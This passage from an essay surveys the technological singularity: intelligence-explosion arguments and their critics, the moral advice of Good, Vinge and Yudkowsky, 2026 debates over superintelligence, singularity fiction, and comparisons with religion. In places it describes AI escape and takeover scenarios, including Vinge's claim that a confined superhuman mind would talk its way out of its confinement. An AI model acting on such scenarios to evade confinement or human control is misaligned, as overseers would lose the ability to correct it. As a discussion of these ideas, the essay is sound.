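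Most believers in an intelligence explosion had in mind a loop in which AI improves AI software, but this may be the weakest loop for their case. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that software research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments use a lot of computing power. If thinking can replace experiments, a thousand times as many AI researchers could make very fast progress with the same chips, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for computing time. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet is among the critics who argue that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would prevent systems from rapidly passing beyond human control.

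### Is intelligence one quantity?

All these arguments compare the intelligence of one system with that of another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, an institute for technology ethics, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the definitions assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale. AI++, for example, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent person 100. If "as far beyond" means a difference, AI++ begins at 199, and machines that improve by 10 per cent per generation would reach it from 100 in eight generations. If it means a ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000 and takes 49 generations.

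Walsh points out that the choice of scale also affects whether there is an explosion at all, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He asks only for a scale that fits our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom. We judge Einstein to be more intelligent than a mouse, but not how many times more, so these judgements support the ranking better than the percentages.

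Chalmers's more interesting answer replaces intelligence with two abilities, which he labels G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. H is an ability we care about that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be skill at programming and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G explodes and H rises with it.

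This version no longer needs a single scale for the whole mind, but it needs other traits to correlate with design ability, and some may do so more than others. Chalmers finds it more plausible that science would improve along with design ability than that happiness would. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is the main evidence for general intelligence, but machines may not share this pattern. An explosion in programming ability could leave judgement or political skill roughly unchanged.

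Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to insist on a definition at the outset. Someone who asks why fire is hot can point to the bright stuff coming out of a heap of sticks without first having a theory of combustion. Similarly, if a program rewrites itself for a week and then invents powerful new technology, it hardly matters whether our definition counts that as self-improvement. He is right about such dramatic cases, but pointing is not enough in slower ones, where some abilities improve quickly and others barely improve, because people would disagree about what they were pointing at.

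### Denying one premise at a time

Before Chalmers, a sceptic could only call the singularity implausible, and a believer could reply by redefining it. Under his analysis, both sides have to take a position on specific claims, some conceptual and some empirical.

| Claim | Kind of question | Someone who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| We can compare the intelligence of people and machines. | Conceptual, until someone picks a scale. Whether abilities rise together is empirical. | Daniel Dennett, who thought any measure that people devise would be too human-centred |
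| There will be AI. | Mostly empirical. Whether intelligent behaviour is enough is conceptual. | Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that the brain may be too complex to copy |
| AI will soon lead to AI+. | Empirical | Walsh, who sees no reason to expect quick improvements in learning algorithms |
| AI+ will soon lead to AI++. | Empirical, once we have a scale | Thorstad, who expects the gains to shrink |
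| No defeater will intervene. | Empirical, and partly a matter of choice | Jesse Prinz, who suggested that we may live in a simulation whose makers would destroy us first |

The last row is the least clear part of the analysis. Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability to create a better system. If slow chip factories count as defeaters, Thorstad can be right about bottlenecks and the conclusion can still be true, because it covers only what happens without defeaters. But the conclusion would then be much less useful for predicting what will happen.

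The conclusion follows logically if the premises hold, but logic alone cannot determine the return on research effort, which on present estimates could be above or below 1. It also cannot show that skill at AI research brings other abilities with it. Chalmers claims only that the case is good enough to take seriously. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, rather than physical limits or diminishing returns. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide not to build their successors.

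## Whether the singularity is a moral idea

If people can decide not to build superhuman machines, as Chalmers thought they might, they can also ask whether they should. They can't answer that question with Good's argument or a growth equation. Yet most of the people who made the singularity famous told their readers what to do about it, and some later changed their advice.

### What the founders told people to do

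Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. On its own, this is a claim about cause and effect, like "the patient's survival depends on an early operation". It becomes an instruction once we add that people ought to survive, which hardly anyone denies.

Good later reversed his instruction to hurry. In 1998, when he was 82, he wrote a third-person biographical note about himself for an award from a society of computer engineers. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He did not withdraw his forecast that machines would design better machines, but it now led him to despair instead of hurry,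 so the instruction must have come from his view of what the machines would do to us.

Vinge's 1993 paper contains less advice than its subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, suggests. Vinge thought that neither confining a machine nor building rules into it would keep people safe. A mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out, and rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from. He also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us.

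But he doubted that familiar ideas of good and evil would apply after the singularity. Those ideas assume separate minds that communicate slowly, whereas superhuman minds might copy themselves and merge. If two minds merged after one had wronged the other, it would be hard to say who owed whom an apology.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 of "the destiny of the human-machine civilization". A destiny is usually something we are meant to reach as well as something that will happen, so the word makes his forecast sound like a purpose. He called the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", but he also promised that people would be able to live as long as they wanted.

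### From believer to activist

In 1991 Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. A page on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, quotes Yudkowsky's recollection that he asked Plus for ownership of the word when he decided to build a movement. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then redefined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. He treated four principles as part of the definition:

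- **Singularity.** Singularitarians may disagree about what the singularity will be like, and he thought their disagreements should make little difference to what they do.
- **Activism.** They must act to make a singularity more likely. He graded this roughly, with 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes up, 50 per cent for looking for chances and 80 per cent for full-scale planning.
- **Ultratechnology.** They must treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology. Someone could believe that it would trigger Armageddon, but had to keep that belief out of the engineering.
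- **Globalism.** Whatever fate they expect for most of humanity, they must be willing to share it.

The last of these is a moral demand, although Yudkowsky presented it as a matter of definition. It is a weak demand, because a person could join in order to become a god if she thought everyone else could become one too. She could also join if she expected the machines to exterminate humanity, as long as she expected to die with the rest. None of the four principles required the singularity to be safe.

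He hoped for what he called the Apotheosis, in which every human could keep growing in mind and character forever. He had once been sure that superintelligent minds would be supremely ethical. He still thought this probable, but he no longer knew whether their ethics would include kindness towards people, and he accepted that they might be right to break us up for spare atoms.

Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked him how he differed from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky answered that outcomes "are not good by default", and that making them good would take hard work that key people might have no immediate incentive to do. He had also stopped using the word "singularity", because people had given it too many incompatible meanings. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published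 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Someone who works to stop people from building superintelligence does not meet the definition of 2000, even if he hopes that people will one day build it safely.

Meanwhile, other people had again broadened the meaning of "Singularitarian". Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that some people apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Some critics now group singularitarianism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

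### Is "singularity" a thick concept?

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who popularized the term in 1985, gave treachery, brutality and courage as examples. If I call an act brutal, I both describe it and condemn it. "Wrong" is a thin concept, because if I call an act wrong, I condemn it but say almost nothing about what it was like.

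One way to test whether a word is thick is to apply it and deny the evaluation. "It was brutal, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds as if the speaker has misunderstood the word. "It was a singularity, and there was nothing bad about it" makes sense, and so does "It was a singularity, and there was nothing good about it". In this respect the word resembles "revolution", since royalists and republicans agreed that France had one in 1789 even though they disagreed about whether it was good.

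The prospect of the singularity makes some people ecstatic and terrifies others, according to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010). Not everyone would see even human extinction as entirely bad, since the magazine also describes the consoling thought that the universe would at least fill with something valuable in itself.

This disagreement does not quite prove that the concept is purely descriptive, because some thick concepts can express either praise or blame. We may admire a negotiator for being ruthless and condemn a landlord for it. But anyone who understands "ruthless" knows what kind of judgement the word expresses, whereas judging a singularity depends mainly on facts that most definitions leave open, such as whether people survive it and whether they wanted it.

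A second test comes from John McDowell, who argued that an outsider could not predict how people would apply a thick concept to new cases without understanding why the concept mattered to them. An engineer with no opinion on whether an intelligence explosion would be good could still recognise one by measuring whether each improvement in AI leads to further improvements. So the intelligence explosion does not seem to be a thick concept.

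Kurzweil's sense is a less clear case, because his definition requires the effects of technology to be deep. Suppose machines take over all scientific research while people go on marrying, raising children and growing old as before. Someone who thinks understanding nature is the highest human activity would call this a deep change, but someone who cares mainly about family life might not. We therefore have to judge what is important in human life to apply Kurzweil's definition, but not whether the change is good. "Progress", which appears in many definitions, is more openly evaluative. People who speak of accelerating progress rather than accelerating change usually imply that things are getting better.

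### A small chance of a very large change

Someone who thinks a singularity is unlikely can still think we should prepare for it. Chalmers argued in 2010 that even a small chance of one is a reason to consider what forms it might take and whether we could influence it. Senator Bernie Sanders made a stronger appeal in November 2026. As Common Dreams reports, he cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?"

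The reasoning multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, or well over a century of malaria deaths at the present rate. But a comparison with other causes also depends on how much our efforts would reduce the danger, which nobody knows. If a billion dollars of research lowered the chance from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it would save 830,000 lives on average, at about $1,200 each. That is less than the several thousand dollars that charity evaluators estimate it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. If the research were only a hundredth as effective, each life would cost about $120,000, and the nets would be a far better use of the money.

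The argument is also less reliable when the probability is tiny. If a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, multiplying the deaths by their probability seems to imply that you should comply, however little you believe him. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", but his own case for working on AI safety does not depend on a small chance, since he told Horgan that he thought disaster was probable if people ignored AI safety. Hinton's figure is also far too large to count as a Pascal's mugging, but it is one expert's judgement, and the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for that figure.

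We also cannot infer from high stakes alone which way to act. Good cited human survival as a reason to build the machine, while Sanders cites it as a reason to ban the machine. People who favour building superintelligence point to the diseases it might cure, so delay could also do harm. The argument from high stakes supports paying attention to the question, but not doing everything in our power.

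### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that paying attention to a speculative future can be a mistake. In *If and Then*, a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, he criticised sentences that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand for immediate concern. An example is "If machines could one day improve themselves without limit, then we must decide now how to share power with them." By the end of the sentence the machines seem to be on their way, and people start debating how to share power with them without asking whether they will ever exist. Nordmann regards ethical concern as scarce, so he thinks attention given to incredible futures is taken away from the technology that people already use.

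Multiplying a loss by its probability keeps the "if" in the calculation. This is a good reply to Nordmann's objection when there is evidence for the probability, but the objection still applies when someone has made the number up, because the calculation makes a guess look like knowledge.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to critics of speculative ethics in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance, and that we should attend to whatever is most valuable, whether in the present or the future. This seems right as a principle, but we would still need a way to compare a present harm that we can measure with a future one that we can't.

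Horgan made a similar charge to Yudkowsky, calling the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered that we cannot learn what machines will do by psychoanalysing the people who talk about them. In one possible world, he said, work on AI safety is unnecessary and the money could have bought mosquito nets. In another, the nets save children who later die because nobody made AI safe. He thought the second more probable, and wanted to start research that people would otherwise regret, thirty years later, not having started.

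His answer rebuts the charge of escapism, since a belief can be both comforting and true. It does not refute Nordmann, who asks people to establish a premise before they worry about its consequences. Yudkowsky in effect accepts that demand and claims to have met it.

Part of the "if" has also come true since 2007. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, so rules for that research would apply to a technology that already exists. The ethics of copying human minds into computers is as speculative as it was then. Some people still think the whole subject is a distraction. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger lies with the people who control the software. A law that limited the power of a few AI companies could address both her concern and the fear of superintelligence.

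### Who is responsible for the inevitable?

If a singularity were bound to happen whatever anyone did, nobody would be to blame for it, just as nobody is to blame for an earthquake. It would also be pointless to ask whether we should have a singularity.

Vinge came close to this view. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation is so valuable to whoever has it that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche. This would make people partly responsible for how the singularity comes, though not for whether it comes. He admitted that it may not be clear which small actions would help.

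Vernor Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable because humans are competitive, but competition consists of choices. Suppose that only five companies can build a superintelligent machine. Each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, because the other four would carry on. But if all five withdrew, nobody would build the machine, so its creation is not inevitable and they would be jointly responsible for it. Believing that the singularity is inevitable may also make it more likely, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop.

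Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity would be a natural event, not destiny, which he defined as something fated to happen regardless of what we do. He said this was why singularitarians were trying to bring it about. But if a singularity depends on what people do, they can also try to prevent it.

The dispute has now reached AI companies. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He opposed any "handover" of society to AI and urged the industry to leave the "default path".

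Two days earlier the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI will probably automate AI research, because such research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. This inference is shaky because AI research also needs experiments, and Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

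Wang opens his essay by declaring that "Superintelligence is arriving", but in a post the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he insisted that "this path is not inevitable". The two statements are consistent if the first describes what will happen unless the companies change course. But then he can't defend Meta's work on superintelligence by saying that it would arrive anyway.

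Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the essay but noted that Wang never says Meta will slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian favours an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated international agreement with China. In his follow-up post, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers instead of recursive self-improvement. Doing so would limit the share of computing power used for self-improvement but not the amount. A company that kept the share at 10 per cent while its total computing power doubled every year would be using eight times as much for self-improvement after three years.

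## The singularity in fiction and art

Vinge said in 1993 that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were perhaps the first people to feel the singularity's effects. More and more, they met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put unimaginable things millions of years away, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time when humans would no longer be in charge.

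### A story nobody could write

Vinge had run into this problem in the 1960s. In his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment, and he once tried to write something similar. *Vinge law*, a page from the LessWrong community, quotes his recollection that the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected the story and told him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them when they are children, disguised or senile.

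Characters more intelligent than any human are hard to write because a writer who sets out a character's reasoning has to do the reasoning first. Yudkowsky made the same point about predicting Deep Blue's moves. Writers can spend a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, and they can make a wild guess turn out to be right, as detective novelists do. So they can portray a mind that is merely faster than ours, and they can show what a better kind of mind achieves, but they can't show its thoughts. Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (1959) stays within this limit. Its narrator writes his own reports while an operation raises his intelligence, but he rises only as far as human genius, and then declines.

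This helps to explain why the idea took shape in fiction. A forecaster can extend a curve to 2080 without describing daily life in that year, but a novelist has to write what the characters say to each other. Hard science fiction writers usually change the technology and imagine how people like us would respond, a method that stops working if the technology also changes the minds that respond.

Writers also can't easily warn people about such a future. Broderick (2012), an Australian novelist and critic who called the singularity "the Spike", wrote that it would leave no knowable disaster like Chernobyl to deplore in advance, "Merely — opacity". Vinge expected other arts to face the same trouble. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

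In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin among the Machines*. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, that machinery already helped to make machinery, and that people were creating their own successors. He ended by calling for war to the death against machines, though it is hard to tell how far he was joking. The letter anticipates part of Good's argument, but Butler thought he could foresee what would follow. He expected the machines to look after us much as we look after horses and dogs. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the singularity traces the "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which led to a ban on AI, back to that novel.

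### Ways round the wall

The simplest way to write about a singularity is to leave the event out. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people from the twenty-first century emerge after fifty million years in suspended animation and find the Earth empty. Raulerson's *Singularities* (2013), a book-length study of the idea in fiction and culture, starts with this novel. Its *Introduction* describes how the characters consider alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war as explanations. One of them uses growth curves to argue that people had learned to increase intelligence, and that what the others call the Extinction was a singularity.

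Raulerson treats transcendence as the only explanation left, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says only that the novel implies it. The caution seems right, because Vinge's survivors would find an empty planet whether everyone else had transcended or died. Someone told only that the future is unknowable couldn't tell which of these to expect either.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge instead limits intelligence by region. Near the centre of the galaxy, thought is barely possible. Farther out, where Earth lies, minds can reach the human level, but nothing can travel faster than light. Beyond that, faster-than-light travel and cleverer machines are possible, and godlike minds live in the outermost region. A crew can therefore approach the singularity by flying outwards and escape it by turning back. Vinge told io9 that the zones make the singularity a matter of space rather than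 time.

*A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on Tor.com, compares this to the rules of a poem. Its author finds the singularity "completely kooky", but thinks that having to avoid it led Vinge to invent one of the best settings in science fiction. The setting is a poor guide to what Vinge expected, though. He told Norwescon, a science-fiction convention, that the zones are "just a fiction to make these stories possible", and his 1993 paper describes nothing similar that would protect the Earth.

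The British writer Charles Stross wrote about the period that Vinge had skipped. His *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family, as Metavert's *Charlie Stross* notes, while machines turn the Solar System into an enormous computer. The main characters copy their minds into software and return from the dead, but they remain recognisably human and watch the greater minds from outside. Each generation takes for granted much of what bewildered its parents. The limit on understanding therefore moves with the person, as Bostrom said it would, and the reader never reaches a single point where understanding ends.

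A drawback of this method is that the characters matter less and less to what happens. Calhoun (2006) opens *Trying to See Past "The Singularity"*, a piece on Stross, by asking how anyone could cope with a universe in which human thoughts matter as little as barking dogs do to air traffic control. Vinge nevertheless called the novel "superb" in 3:AM's *Time Will Tell*.

Other writers made fun of the idea. In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Christ will carry the faithful to heaven. The characters have a reason to sneer, though people often quote the line as a verdict on the whole subject. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, explains that the characters belong to a force guarding humanity against posthuman minds and are planning a pre-emptive attack on an enemy whose goals they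 can't understand.

The wording of the phrase has changed since then. Shalizi's review of the 1998 edition, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, uses "for", but by 2008 Stross was crediting MacLeod with "the rapture of the nerds", in an interview quoted by Canavan (2008). Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that MacLeod's novel was the first to use the phrase. Readers in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), also traced it to that novel. But people had been arguing about the singularity on mailing lists for years before the novel came out, so the joke may be older.

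In that interview, Stross complained that other writers had misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything.

### What scholars make of the stories

Stross also compared Vinge's idea to a turd in the punchbowl of science fiction, which nobody who wants a drink can ignore. Raulerson named a chapter, *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, after this remark. He argues that since the mid-1990s writers such as Stross, MacLeod and Cory Doctorow have accepted Vinge's premise but rejected his view that "you have to be there" to write about what follows. They know that describing the incomprehensible is a paradox, but they do it anyway, usually with a joke. Raulerson thinks an older kind of story, which made earnest and checkable claims about the real future, may have ended. This could be true even if no singularity ever comes, since even a wrong forecast can make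 writers lose confidence in prediction.

Frelik notes that singularity stories look like the most scientific kind of science fiction, yet if nobody can extrapolate past the singularity, one vision of what follows is as good as another. He found few stories in *Digital Rapture*, a 2012 anthology, that made the future feel truly alien, probably because readers still have to understand the story.

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works about AI more broadly, both fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

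| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity in the process |
| Ease: machines free people from work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: machines satisfy every desire | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

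Control links the hope and fear in each pair. We hope for a machine that fights for us, but fear it once we lose control of it.

None of the eight categories is about speed or unpredictability, although many definitions of the singularity depend on one or the other. This may be because it is hard to hope for or fear a future without imagining something in it. Writers seem to fill in the unknown with older wishes, such as living longer or working less. Raulerson similarly reads the singularity as a metaphor for people's anxieties and hopes. But Cave and Dihal's categories describe stories from the English-speaking West, and stories from other traditions may fall into different categories.

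The influence of such stories on the public is harder to judge. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*, and 44 per cent had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than us. When 622 of them explained AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. Every work they named was a film or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* was named most often, with six mentions, while *The Terminator* had two. The researchers point out that these numbers are too small to measure any film's influence. People can also absorb an idea from a film without mentioning it.

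### An artistic idea?

One might conclude that the singularity is fundamentally an artistic idea. Vinge encountered it as a problem in writing fiction before he published it as a forecast, and the publisher of Raulerson's book describes it as a trope "conceived in science fiction". People also find it hard to explain without metaphors such as a wall, a horizon or a black hole.

The singularity has the shape of a plot, with rising action, a climax and a transformed world. The critic Frank Kermode observed that we hear a clock's identical ticks as "tick-tock" because we like an interval to have an ending. People may impose a similar structure on growth curves. An exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, but people who tell its history tend to place one in their own lifetime, where it makes a better story.

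The singularity also has an artistic effect, which Maisonneuve describes as sublime in the sense of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer for whom the sublime combined terror with awe. Burke thought that obscurity makes things more terrible, and that danger can delight us only from a certain distance. Vinge seems to have felt the need for such distance when he wrote in 1993 that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

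The idea of the singularity came only partly from fiction, since neither Ulam nor Good was writing fiction. Vinge told Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the idea independently. He was not a neutral source, but Butler and Good both wrote about machines overtaking people before he did, which supports his view.

Coming entirely from novels would not make the idea of the singularity false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. Wells also described a machine for travelling through time in *The Time Machine*, which nobody has built. Both ideas reached the public through the same novelist, so we can't tell from their origin which of them engineers could use.

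Fiction can also attract attention, money and researchers to a technology before it works, though this does not make the technology possible. In *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike*, Raulerson (2011) reviews Colin Milburn's *Nanovision*, a study of how scientists write about nanotechnology. Milburn argues that science and science fiction influence each other in this field. He says researchers imagine astonishing machines and then try to build them, while insisting that they are not writing fiction. Raulerson finds this persuasive, but he notes that, on Milburn's own evidence, the imagined future has mostly helped to sell products such as cosmetics, music players and "nano energy underclothes".

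The artistic reading therefore holds better for some senses of the singularity than for others. We can describe the intelligence explosion without imagery and try to measure it. The prediction horizon relies much more on imagery, and it also gave novelists the most trouble.

### What a story can show

Novelists have to work out details of the singularity that a definition can leave out. Kurzweil's definition describes a deep and irreversible change, but not what happens to people who want no part of it. In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Doctorow and Stross, a Welsh potter stays on Earth after his parents have moved into a vast computer network. He later has to testify before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body. The novel is a farce, but it raises the serious question of whether people who stay behind would keep any rights.

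Robert R. Chase's "Soldier of the Singularity" (2008), which Raulerson discusses in *Two Posthumanisms, Three Singularities*, is about an AI that names itself "The Singularity" and claims to be the next stage of evolution. One of its robot soldiers turns out to be a traumatised girl in a metal shell, whom the AI has indoctrinated to believe she is a machine. The story leads us to ask who might gain from announcing a singularity, which no definition of the term would have prompted us to ask.

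We can learn much less from stories about how likely any of this is, because their authors choose what happens under pressures unrelated to probability. A novel needs characters, so novelists have a reason to avoid futures in which everyone dies early on, although Vinge listed extinction as a possibility in his paper. They have just as much reason to avoid a future in which AI improves a little and then stops.

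Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. A second group estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher estimate. The first event can't be more likely than the second, because it is one way for the second to happen, but it makes a better story. If a plot requires five independent developments, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 17 per cent. A vivid novel about the singularity is therefore almost certainly wrong as a forecast, even if a singularity is coming. Reading one is no reason to think a singularity more likely, unless it suggests a mechanism we can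 test.

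## The case for and against calling it a religion

People who repeat MacLeod's joke about "the Rapture for nerds" are calling the singularity a religion for people who think they have outgrown religion. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a religion, and scholars disagree about that at least as much as people disagree about the singularity.

### Three ways to define a religion

In 1871 the English anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed "the belief in Spiritual Beings" as a minimum definition of religion. By this test, expecting a singularity is not religious, because Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a physical object. But the French sociologist Émile Durkheim objected that the test excludes forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter. It would also exclude a congregation that prayed to a computer, if its members thought the computer was made of ordinary matter.

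Other scholars define religion by what it does for people. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the way people work out what it means to be human by comparing themselves with the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci argues that transhumanist groups fit this definition. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds, and he thinks these groups give their members transcendence, purpose and community. But the definition is broad. Chidester himself has written about baseball, Coca-Cola and rock and roll as religion in American life, so calling the singularity a religion in this sense is not much of a criticism.

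We can also treat religions as a family, as Wittgenstein treated games. In 1967 the American philosopher William Alston listed nine features that religions tend to have, without requiring all of them in every case:

- belief in supernatural beings;
- a distinction between sacred and ordinary objects;
- rituals directed at the sacred objects;
- a moral code with divine backing;
- characteristic feelings such as awe;
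- prayer;
- a picture of the whole world and the individual's place in it;
- a way of life organised around that picture;
- a community that shares all this.

Roman Catholicism has all nine features. The activist singularitarian Yudkowsky described in 2000 has a picture of where the world is going, organises his life around it, and probably feels some awe and has some community. He has no gods, prayers, rituals or sacred objects. Having four of the nine features makes this a borderline case of religion, and a committed communist would have about as many.

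The answer also depends on what we are classifying. Christianity is a religion, but the prediction that Christ will return is only one belief within it. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agrees with another writer that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views. Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, is an example of this compatibility.

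| Definition of religion | Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion | A group that hopes to copy its members' minds into computers | A church that worships a future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in supernatural beings | No | No | No, if the AI is only a machine |
| Social function | No, since a forecast alone creates no community | Yes | Yes, if people take part |
| Family resemblance | No | Borderline | Probably |

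### Ancestors and parallels

The historian David Noble made the broadest case for a religious origin in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), he wrote that modern technology and modern faith "are merged, and always have been". Noble argued that Christians in medieval Europe came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and that similar hopes later inspired people working on space flight, AI and genetic engineering. If he is right, the singularity has religious origins, but so does the rocket, which works regardless of its builders' religious hopes.

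Geraci's case is more specific because he compares texts. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. He found the same elements in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. His later work, including *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), adds further parallels.

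| Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| The world is divided between good and evil. | Mind is valuable, and the body holds it back. |
| Good people suffer under evil powers. | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. |
| God will soon establish a perfect kingdom. | Evolution will soon produce a world of intelligent machines. |
| The saved receive glorified bodies and live for ever. | People upload their minds into machines and live for ever. |
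| The dead rise. | Future minds simulate the dead in enough detail to restore them. |
| God has fixed the outcome in advance. | Technological progress makes the outcome inevitable. |
| Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final transformation. | Robots create a comfortable life on Earth before biological life gives way to machines. |

These parallels are close, and Kurzweil was open about them. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. But most of the parallels depend on uploading, which is not part of every idea of the singularity. In his 1965 paper, Good does not divide mind from body or promise that anyone will live for ever. The comparison therefore fits Kurzweil's sense of the singularity much better than it fits the intelligence explosion.

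Some of the parallels also appear outside religion. The campaign against smallpox had an ancient enemy that caused great suffering, a promise of final victory within a few years, and a vision of a world free of the disease for ever. Doctors recorded the last natural case in 1977. A comparison should also count the differences. The ancient texts promise that God will judge the wicked, while Moravec and Kurzweil describe no judgement.

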